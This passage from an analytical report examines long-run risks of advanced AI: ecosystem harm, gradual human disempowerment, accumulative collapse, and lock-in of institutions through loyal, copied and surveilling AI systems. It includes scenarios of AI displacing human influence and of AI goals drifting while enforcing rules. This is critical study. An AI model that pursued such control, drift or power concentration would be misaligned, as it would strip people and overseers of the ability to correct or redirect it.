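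Landry concludes in *How 'Human-Human' dynamics give way to 'Human-AI' and then 'AI-AI' dynamics* that if AGI comes to exist and continues to exist, the environment will eventually become lethal to the whole human species. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that ecosystem-wide extinction would take less than 500 years. One reason is that factories can make hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. Another is that machines could reuse software that already works, whereas life had to start from scratch. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than life did, but they aren't enough to derive the 500-year figure.

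Petillo and several readers agree that the argument depends on the claim about control. One objection, in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, is that small errors need not build up. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a more intelligent system could devote even more resources to backups and repairs. A defender of the theory replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier disasters. The theory claims that failures must multiply until nobody can correct them, but this example shows only that control sometimes fails.

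A reader who asked for the proof received a summary and an explanation of why the full reasoning is hard to convey. Even a valid proof that control must eventually fail would not show when. If the annual risk of losing control were 0.01%, control would have a 97% chance of lasting three centuries. If the risk were 1%, the chance would be 5%. Over the next few hundred years, the annual risk therefore matters more than whether control must eventually fail.

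The claim that machines need conditions incompatible with life is also weaker than it looks. Making chips takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person, but these are contained inside the equipment, and plants can grow outside the factory. Machines would threaten all life only if they spread almost everywhere or polluted the places they didn't occupy.

Readers of Ellen's 2023 post *The Control Problem* suggested ways that machines might not harm Earth's ecosystems. One was that the machines could move into space. Ellen replied that some would stay and multiply, just as an invasive species in Australia would not all leave for another island. A critic then pointed to India, where the Hindu majority has not eaten cows for generations, even though cows are an obvious source of food. Another reader noted that a sacred cow can graze on other people's land, which helps families with little of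 their own, so people may have benefited from this restraint. That makes the example less convincing, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to make restraint beneficial. The critic concluded that Landry and Ellen had described a plausible danger but had not shown that it is inevitable, which seems right.

### How AI could help ecosystems

According to O'Neill and colleagues, over 80% of studies portray AI's environmental effects as positive. Most of these studies consider how AI could help with a particular problem and neglect its wider effects on the economy, so the figure is a poor guide to AI's overall effect on the environment. Some of the benefits could still be large and long-lasting.

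The largest effect on ecosystems may come from farming. The land a society needs for farming is the amount of food it demands divided by the yield per hectare. If AI helped farmers double their yields while demand rose by half, farmland could shrink by a quarter. Farms and pastures cover a little under half of the world's habitable land, so even a one-tenth cut would free between 4 and 5 million square kilometres. That is nearly the area of solar panels needed to supply ten times today's energy use. Cheaper food could prevent this benefit by raising demand, which is a rebound effect, and people might build on the spare land. If they left it alone, three centuries would be long enough for much of it to become mature forest.

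AI can also make clean energy cheaper, for instance by adjusting the turbines in a wind farm so that the farm produces more power overall. Pérez-Ortiz classes this as a "tame" problem, with a clear goal and an easy way to measure success. The benefit to ecosystems depends on clean power replacing coal and gas instead of adding to them. Oil companies also use AI, and Schön and colleagues warn that it speeds up exploration and makes new sites worth drilling. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels affects the climate for centuries, so leaving these fuels in the ground permanently would have a lasting benefit.

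Pérez-Ortiz calls conservation a "wicked" problem because people disagree about the goal and every intervention changes the situation. Cameras that identify animals can help rangers find poachers, but they may also record local people and turn them against a reserve. Research on AI and the environment relies heavily on satellite images and gives less attention to soil and interactions between species because they are harder to observe. A forest could look healthy in satellite images even after hunters had killed most of its animals.

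Better monitoring is most valuable when it gives people time to save a species, because extinction is permanent and a recovered population can sustain itself long after the project that saved it ends. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on the findings, and a public map of the last survivors would also help poachers.

Machines might do some of this work themselves. *Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) asks whether a deep-learning system could sustain natural processes at a chosen site without direct human intervention. Some projects already partly automate reseeding and the removal of invasive species. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether the site still needs the machines afterwards. If robots clear the rats from a remote island, its seabirds may thrive for centuries without further help. A marsh that stays wet only because an automated system runs the pumps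 will dry out when they stop, and even while they run it has less ecological integrity than a marsh that sustains itself. The designers would also have to decide which species belong at a site, which is hard when the climate is changing. A system that kept restoring the plants of 2026 might prevent changes that would let the ecosystem survive.

Pérez-Ortiz proposes *planet-centred AI*, in which designers would treat the integrity and limits of ecosystems as a constraint from the start, as they treat safety when designing a bridge. As evidence that ecosystems are neglected, Pérez-Ortiz cites studies finding that only 16 to 26% of AI ethics guidelines deal explicitly with ecosystems, sustainability or non-human life. These figures are good evidence of what guideline writers care about, but weaker evidence of what AI does, since a company can ignore a guideline or protect a wetland without one.

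Pérez-Ortiz also claims that AI systems designed without regard to their wider consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Researchers could test this by comparing similar systems designed with and without attention to those consequences, but they would need to agree on a measure of instability.

### Which premises decide between harm and benefit

AI could plausibly reduce the damage done by producing each tonne of food or unit of energy, but total damage also depends on how much people and machines produce. If output doubles, damage per unit must halve to keep the total steady. If output grows 20-fold, as it could even if people still had to do one task in twenty, damage per unit must fall by 95%, and if output grows 100-fold, by 99%. Efficiency gains might therefore be enough in a slowly growing economy, but they would be unlikely to offset explosive industrial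 growth.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose caps on total resource use, and argue that developing AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth would be dangerous. If a factory becomes more efficient under a cap, it leaves more resources for others to use, but without a cap its owner may build another factory. Breakthrough Journal's more hopeful view could also prove right, but only if people spend some of their new wealth on leaving land alone. Nature reserves do this directly by protecting the forest inside them, however fast the economy outside grows.

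To protect an old forest for three hundred years, a cap or a reserve has to survive every government in that time, because a mining company needs to win only once to destroy the forest. What happens to ecosystems therefore depends heavily on whether people who want to protect them keep the power to do so.

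## Arguments about gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. People could lose the power to protect a forest, or anything else they value, without anyone taking that power by force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system ever sought power, provided that machines did most jobs better and more cheaply than people.

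### How the argument works

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
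4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The unusual claim is that much of the influence usually credited to votes and rights has come from society's dependence on people. A mine owner who would prefer to pay nothing still has to keep the miners fed, and a general can't fight a war if the soldiers go home. Culture has faced a similar limit, because a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to die out with them. Tom Davidson, who doubts much of the argument, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this limit would disappear once machines could do the work.

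If taxes on people's work brought in 60% of a government's revenue, a month-long general strike would cost it about 5% of a year's revenue, so ministers would have good reason to listen to workers. If AI then took over most jobs and the government taxed the automated firms instead, work might bring in only 6% of revenue, and the same strike would cost 0.5%. Schools would also become harder to justify, because the taxes children later paid as working adults would no longer cover the cost of their education.

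Suppose the firms that supply most of a state's money want to drain a marsh for a data centre, and the people who live beside it object. The residents can still vote, but they have nothing they can withhold from the state, while the firms can threaten to build abroad. The firms also run the AI systems that write the news and keep people company, and these systems describe the marsh as a source of mosquitoes. By the next election, fewer voters care about the marsh. The government approves the data centre, the firms grow, and the state depends on them even more.

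Nobody in this scenario breaks the law or tries to disempower anyone. People would normally use one social system to correct another, for instance by passing a law to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes difficult when firms can use their wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

People may keep more influence through voting than proponents of the gradual-loss argument expect. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they turn out to vote. But the soldiers, officials and nurses in those countries expect to grow old themselves, so they also have a reason to want pensioners treated well. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when nearly all its voters are in the economic position of pensioners.

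### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Its government can pay its bills without taxing many people, so it needs their consent less. Kuwait, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and employs most of its working citizens. In 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Kuwaitis remained well off, which suggests that people can lose influence long before their living standards fall.

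The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the source of a government's money does not by itself determine how it treats its people. Countries that already have strong courts and parliaments when they automate may also remain democratic.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even an oil-rich ruler needs human soldiers and officials. These people can refuse orders, and governments have fallen because troops would not fire on a crowd. A state with automated police and administration would lack this check. Oil states are also recent, so they provide little evidence about what would happen over three centuries.

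### From accumulated damage to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent route that does not require a single superintelligent machine. According to the *accumulative hypothesis*, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, whose figures are illustrative and not forecasts. Fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, criminals break into networked fridges and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and false stories that had circulated for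 years turn neighbours against one another. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Slow damage of this kind could be easy to miss. Suppose only a once-in-a-thousand-years shock could overwhelm a society, until accumulated harms weaken it so much that a once-in-a-century shock could do so. Its hazard rate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% a year, but in an ordinary year it might look much the same.

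One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence early in the outbreak, and the first vaccines were ready within a year. The example shows that disruption can spread quickly, but not that the world would be unable to recover.

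The two accounts describe very different outcomes over centuries. Under gradual disempowerment, societal stability could remain high. A month after a flood, the trains would be running and the council would be meeting, but its decisions would no longer depend on what residents wanted. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society would collapse and the council would stop meeting. The effects on ecosystems might also differ. A collapse would close mines and factories, though desperate people might cut down the nearest forest for fuel. Gradual disempowerment could leave an automated economy doubling in size every year or two, with nobody able to restrain it.

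Drift could also make a collapse more likely. If an electricity company has replaced everyone who knew how to restart the grid by hand, a blackout that would once have lasted a day could last for weeks.

### Whether people would resist

Both accounts assume that AI keeps advancing and spreading without serious interruption. Jedlička considers this unlikely in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique that examines social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions change what a technology does.

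Jedlička's main objection is that feedback in these accounts only makes matters worse. In real societies it can also slow a trend, because people notice what is happening to them and organise. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. People also tend to push back when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. Others may grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI firms for their living, and could form a rival movement to defend the technology.

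Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects human influence to follow many diverging paths rather than decline in the same way worldwide.

Jedlička uses *social singularity* for the point at which the mere prospect of extremely advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development. For example, a prediction of runaway AI could frighten people into preventing it. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure.

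The historical examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, yet mechanisation went ahead. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect, and that crushing one can strengthen the existing order. Drift could also continue for a long time before an uprising interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent revolution.

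Conflict is not reassuring, because riots and wars turn a blackout into a catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's scenario. If the critique is right, a smooth, worldwide loss of human influence is less likely, but collapse may be more likely. Over 300 years, a ten-year interruption would matter little unless people used it to change their institutions.

### Owners, AI representatives and second thoughts

Davidson objects that people who lose their wages could still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, governments can tax these at more than 50% and share out the money. This would concentrate power among a few people, but humans would still hold it. Davidson also doubts that presidents and company heads would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. Assuming that engineers can make AI do what people intend,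 Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

However, ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live entirely on dividends have no wages with which to rebuild their savings if they lose them. Formal rights can also outlast real power. Britain still collects customs duties in the King's name, although the King no longer decides the rates or how to spend the money. This is an imperfect analogy for a gradual loss of influence, because English kings lost power partly through force, and later monarchs knew what they were giving up. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled an invasion.

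It may make little difference to the people living beside the marsh whether they lose out to machines or to a few rich owners, but it could greatly affect the marsh itself, because a human owner might decide to save it.

Another proposal is to give everyone an AI representative to argue for their interests. Jan Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help a little, but companies and governments would also have representatives and could afford better ones. At present a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap AI model would probably lose to the best one available. A company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while those of a million citizens would be working towards different ones.

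One reader answered that the government could run the scheme and give every citizen an equally powerful representative, like a giant parliament. That would deal with the inequality, but only if the government still wanted its citizens to have influence. Kulveit similarly concludes that people would need both better software and a state committed to empowering them.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but that depends on people noticing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that delegation can lead to more delegation. Institutions cut back human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive next to AI. People then lose practice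 at making decisions and find it harder to challenge the ones AI makes.

People can relearn a skill if they have records, time and permission to try, so *Policy myopia* goes too far in concluding that the loss of human influence becomes irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a more careful definition, in which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

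### How AI could make societies more stable

AI could also strengthen the institutions that these accounts expect it to weaken. Better forecasts could give a town two more days' warning of a flood. An automated benefits office could take hours instead of weeks to pay families who had lost their homes, and AI translators could help them fill in the forms. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend investing in forecasting, faster democratic processes and tools for bargaining. If such improvements halved a society's hazard rate from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, its chance of surviving three centuries would rise from 55% to 74%.

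Cooperation may be the most valuable of these benefits, because competition drives much of the drift. Suppose two rival countries agree to keep people in charge of their weapons. Each gains 3 points a year while both comply. A country that cheats gains 5 a year until its rival finds out, after which both automate and gain 1 a year from then on. Let *d* be how much a country values next year's points compared with this year's. If cheating comes to light after one year, complying pays as long as

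3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

This holds when *d* is at least 0.5. If discovery takes two years, *d* must be at least 0.71. AI that exposed cheating sooner could therefore sustain an agreement between less patient rivals. Davidson expects repeated dealings of this kind to make cooperation stable, but they would not if one year of cheating gave a country a lead that its rival could never close.

AI systems that help institutions could also make them more dependent on AI. An automated benefits office can be a great help after a flood, but not if the flood cuts off its power and nobody remembers how to pay claims by hand. Whether people can still take over may matter more to an institution's strength than how well the AI performs on a normal day.

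Some people would go further and let AI make important decisions permanently. Davidson argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. In November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang publicly opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep agency over the future.

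Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but sees a case for automating tasks such as driving or designing cancer drugs. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

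All of this shows only what the leaders said they intended. They were speaking during a political row, a week after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and none of them can bind their successors. The gradual disempowerment argument also casts doubt on Amodei's distinction, because people could hand over government one task at a time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

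### What to look for in the coming decades

Neither account needs three centuries before anyone can test it. Both imply changes that researchers could observe within a few decades.

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | As taxes on work shrink, governments follow voters' wishes less, even where services remain good | Highly automated states still follow voters' wishes, and take decisions back from AI when voters ask |
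| Accumulative hypothesis | Shocks of similar size spread further and recovery takes longer | Recovery gets faster as the use of AI grows |
| Jedlička's critique | Opposition changes how countries use AI, and their paths diverge | Protests fade and countries automate in much the same way |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic activity and of popular culture, along with its role in making laws. These figures would show that AI was replacing people, but not that people were losing influence, because a country might automate nearly everything and still do what its voters wanted. Comparing countries that automate at different speeds would be more informative, especially if researchers began before the differences appeared.

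Some signs of drift away from human values could appear early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less and less, the drift will have begun while people are still working.

Recovery times after small shocks would be much stronger evidence than the absence of a collapse, because small shocks happen often and a few decades without a collapse are likely even at a fairly high hazard rate.

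A more direct test would be to return a decision from AI to people. For example, a city could switch off the AI in its benefits office for a week each year and ask the staff to pay claims themselves. If they managed it every year, they would still have a realistic way to regain control. If the city stopped the test because it had become too disruptive, that would also be a warning sign.

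## Arguments about lasting lock-in

A city that can no longer return its benefits office to human control might be stuck for only a generation, but some writers argue that AI could also make an arrangement last for centuries or far longer. This could happen even if humans keep control of AI, because a government could use AI systems it fully commands to make its own rules permanent.

### What counts as lock-in

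*Path dependence* means that earlier events limit which outcomes remain possible later, or make some more likely than others. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist Brian Arthur's model of path dependence, in which an option becomes more rewarding as more people choose it. In its version, the benefit of handing work to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other users.

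Suppose 100 farms choose between two planning programs. On its own, program A is worth 5 points to a farm and program B is worth 8, and each gains 0.1 points for every farm that uses it, because neighbours share data and advice. If 80 farms already use A, it is worth 13 points and B about 10, so no farm switches on its own. If all 100 used B, each would get 18 points, compared with 15 if all used A. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar trap for values, in which institutions shape people, people shape AI and AI shapes institutions, so that change in all three slows down.

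*Lock-in* is a stronger condition than the farmers' situation, which they could escape by holding a meeting, and it lasts much longer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) says a feature becomes locked in at a certain date if an extremely well-informed observer would find its long-run form notably uncertain before then, but would give only a much smaller set of outcomes a real chance afterwards. The paper avoids the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, under which key aspects of civilisation become "almost impossible to change", because it depends on who is supposed to be able to change them. For example, an immortal dictator could always be able to free his prisoners but never want to.

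MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), sees no sharp line between path dependence and lock-in, which he treats as a large amount of predictable path dependence. A rule has a 90% chance of lasting 300 years if its chance of ending is about 0.035% a year. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending would have to be about one in ten million a year. Lasting three centuries is therefore much easier than lasting the longer period that Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss.

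A locked-in world can be good or terrible. A reader of *Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 post on possible routes to lock-in, imagined a future that is good for people while other sentient beings suffer permanently for human convenience, like factory farming on a larger scale. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to lock in some basic human rights, and that some stability may be needed to stop worse values from taking hold permanently. They suggest an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

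### How AGI could preserve a set of goals

Their argument assumes AGI, but not AI far beyond human ability. It has three parts.

The first is about storing goals. People can't learn from a written constitution what its founders would have thought of a technology they never imagined. An AI system could discuss thousands of hard cases with the founders, learn their views in detail, and answer questions centuries later. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

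The second part is about carrying out the goals. Institutions now depend on people, who have desires of their own, but AGI systems could do every essential job instead. The institution could reset these systems often to a state it had already tested, and use copies less exposed to new ideas to supervise the others. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers.

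Such lock-in requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which is an unsolved problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems could be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban less reliable rivals, and the systems' goals would only have to be close to the founders'.

The third part of the argument is that an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could protect itself against disruption by keeping copies of everything it needs all over the world. Ord puts the risk of a natural catastrophe that permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century, so natural disasters would be a small threat over 300 years.

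People who opposed the institution would be a bigger worry, but it could assign an AI system to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 a year per person watched. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of those rates, watching one person would cost about $2,400 a year after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary.

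They consider the first and third parts solid and the second less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology altogether. This supports the claim that lasting lock-in is feasible, but it also shows how much a society might have to sacrifice.

### What ended past regimes

No regime has ever achieved lasting lock-in, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes fell for reasons that AGI could remove.

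| What ended or changed regimes | Example | How AGI might remove it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies | Most of the world's major powers agree to one, or someone imposes it |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese ideology | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | The rulers' values don't change during their longer lives |
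| Technological and social change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power would be too far ahead for an invention to overturn it, and major inventions might eventually run out | Nobody else finds a decisive weapon first |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems would replace soldiers and officials | The systems stay loyal, and the regime stays much stronger than its people |

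Several causes can act together. Tokugawa Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, because other countries had kept developing weapons.

The evidence about ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age.

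Finnveden and colleagues say their list of causes may be incomplete, and over centuries any missing causes could greatly affect a regime's chance of survival. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of ending each year. If the four causes account for 95% of that risk and AGI removes them all, the regime has an 86% chance of lasting 300 years. If they account for only 70%, the chance is 41%. The lifespans of past states can help us estimate the initial risk, but not how much of it AGI would remove.

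### When copies fail together

*Error correction* keeps information intact by storing it with enough redundancy to repair any damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies. Suppose an institution stores its constitution on five computers, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and replaces the failed ones at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is

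0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Over 300 years, the chance of losing the constitution is about 3 in 100 million.

Now suppose all five computers run the same software, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that a bad update erases them all. The yearly chance of total loss becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.001

This is ten million times higher, and it adds up to a 26% chance of loss over 300 years. Adding five more computers running the same software would leave the chance at 26%, so the institution would do better to run different software on one of the original five.

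Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled data loss in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, using figures for real disks. With two copies, and a check for hidden damage three times a year, data would last 6,129 years on average if faults were independent. If one fault made a second ten times as likely, the average would fall to 613 years, and the chance of loss over three centuries would rise from about 5% to 39%. With no checks, the average would be 32 years, even if faults were independent.

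Copies kept far apart can still fail from the same cause. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over correctly. But the chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and the backup eventually failed too. Copies can also share an administrator, a decryption key or an owner who goes bankrupt.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise that only small hardware faults occur independently. They argue that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy copies spread around the world. A shared flaw in the AI systems' judgement would be harder to deal with. If five systems each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a rule, a majority will misread it about once in 100,000 cases. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance that a majority will misread the rule is still 1%. Copies of a single system are likely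 to have the same blind spots. Systems with different designs would share fewer of them, but might disagree about what the rule means.

### How short-lived control could extend itself

MacAskill argues that lock-in could come about in more ways than through a permanent world government. Some of the mechanisms would give people more control over the future:

- AGI could enforce a constitution, or a treaty between rival countries.
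- Leaders could live indefinitely or copy themselves. MacAskill imagines a Stalin whose copies fill the Politburo, the police and the army.
- People could design new beings to approve of the regime, which would then have no need to spy on them.
- People could alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable.

Other developments would reduce disruption. There might be no more surprising technologies left to discover, or a small group might come to hold most of the power. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that countries could no longer conquer one another, which would allow lock-in even in a world divided among many countries.

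A ruler would not need all this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and then uses the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*. Five such periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to 310 years. If the government has a 90% chance of securing each period, it has a 59% chance of lasting that long. If it could secure only ten years at a time, at the same odds, it would need 31 successes in a row and would have a 4% chance.

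The argument therefore depends mostly on the doubling, which MacAskill supports with a plausible story rather than data. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect some of it. Technical and political change could become so fast that leaders would need much more stable institutions just to survive their own lifetimes. Once they had built these, making them more stable might take little extra effort. But a ruler's enemies would also have ten years to prepare.

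### Rot, drift and rivals

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Cities and nations outlive their members, but often change greatly in their values. Software doesn't age as people do, but it becomes harder to maintain. Hanson also doubts that one AI will suddenly outgrow all its rivals, or that an AI's values will stay neatly separate from the rest of its thinking.

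In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how programmers add features haphazardly until the parts of a program become entangled. Each change then takes more work than the last, and eventually someone has to rewrite the program from scratch. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and a world government might too, with no competitor to replace it.

An AI-run institution could repair its program by restoring a clean backup, but the restored version would have to deal with a world that had changed since the backup was made. The institution could try to prevent such changes, though rivers would still shift course and crops would still catch new diseases. Institutional decay may also strengthen lock-in for a while, since a tangled legal system can be almost impossible to reform even when everyone dislikes it.

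Drift inside the AI systems is a related problem. Error correction protects stored data, but it doesn't stop a system from changing its goals as it correctly processes new information. Suppose an AI system is told to protect "wild" rivers, and after a century of watching engineers repair them it starts to count a repaired river as wild. This change could be drift or learning. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They suggest letting a less experienced copy of the system examine its reasoning. A very cautious institution could also keep its systems away from unsettling ideas, and even halt progress in philosophy.

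Human values would change without AI too. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that culture can change what people want quite quickly. The right comparison for a locked-in future is therefore a world whose values keep changing, perhaps in ways people today would hate.

Competition may be the hardest source of change to remove. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks technology could greatly reduce disruption from ageing, generational change, natural events and governments' limited control over their own societies. But a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky suggests that the first country to develop very advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, that the great powers might agree to divide up territory, or that defence might become easier than attack. He calls this one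 of the less developed parts of his case and says he is "far from confident" in it.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. If each has a 50% chance of arising when the others are absent, there is a 12.5% chance that none does. Competition can also have lasting effects. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming spread partly because it fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights between the two groups. Farming went on to transform much of the Earth's land, although nobody had planned this or tried to make it permanent.

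An unforeseen invention could upset even a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such an invention could overcome a very large lead, but they are unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world. Such a hack is another way copies of an institution could fail together.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing that lasting lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. If AGI arrives, if developers can give it reliable goals, and if most of the world's powers back an institution and let it defend itself, that institution could probably last for centuries. This possibility is a good reason not to assume that the future will be as changeable as the past, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such an institution.

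One argument that lock-in will eventually happen is that a society that avoids it this year can still choose it next year, while a locked-in society is unlikely to choose to leave. Over millions of years this would make lock-in almost certain, but over 300 years its likelihood depends on the yearly chance. Researchers have no record from which to estimate that chance, because no society has yet had the technology for lasting lock-in.

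MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. Both claims are his personal judgements. He also cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 90% chance that AGI will arrive by 2100, but that covers only the first of the conditions.

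### Locked-in rules for forests and wetlands

Lock-in could help a nature reserve survive changes of government. If a law protecting a forest has a 0.5% chance of being repealed each year, it has a 22% chance of lasting three centuries. If AI enforcement cut the yearly chance of repeal to 0.01%, the law's chance of lasting that long would be 97%.

The same machinery could protect a rule that lets people destroy habitats. Suppose a law allows developers to drain 1% of the remaining wetland each year. About 61% of the wetland will be left if voters repeal the law after 50 years, but only about 5% if they can't repeal it for 300 years.

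Weaker forms of lock-in can already harm ecosystems. Schön and colleagues warn that companies often use AI to make existing polluting industries more efficient, which helps those industries last. They also describe a "governance lock-in", in which regulators focus on AI's direct environmental impacts and neglect its wider effects. People could still reverse these choices, but expensive, long-lived infrastructure makes that harder.

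Even a well-meant rule could fail if the landscape changed. Suppose a law protects a coastal marsh within fixed boundaries. As the sea rises, the marsh may move inland, and after two centuries the law could be protecting open water while developers build on the new marsh. An AI system that understood the law's purpose could move the boundary, but it would need the freedom to interpret the law, and that freedom might also allow its goals to drift. Citizens could keep the power to amend the law, but then developers could campaign for changes too.

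## Measurements of AI systems in use today

Lasting lock-in is still hypothetical, but researchers can already measure some of what deployed AI systems use and do. The results give a starting size for several impact pathways. Most are estimates, in which an analyst counts something visible, such as chips sold, and multiplies that count by an assumption about how people use the chips.

### Electricity and carbon dioxide

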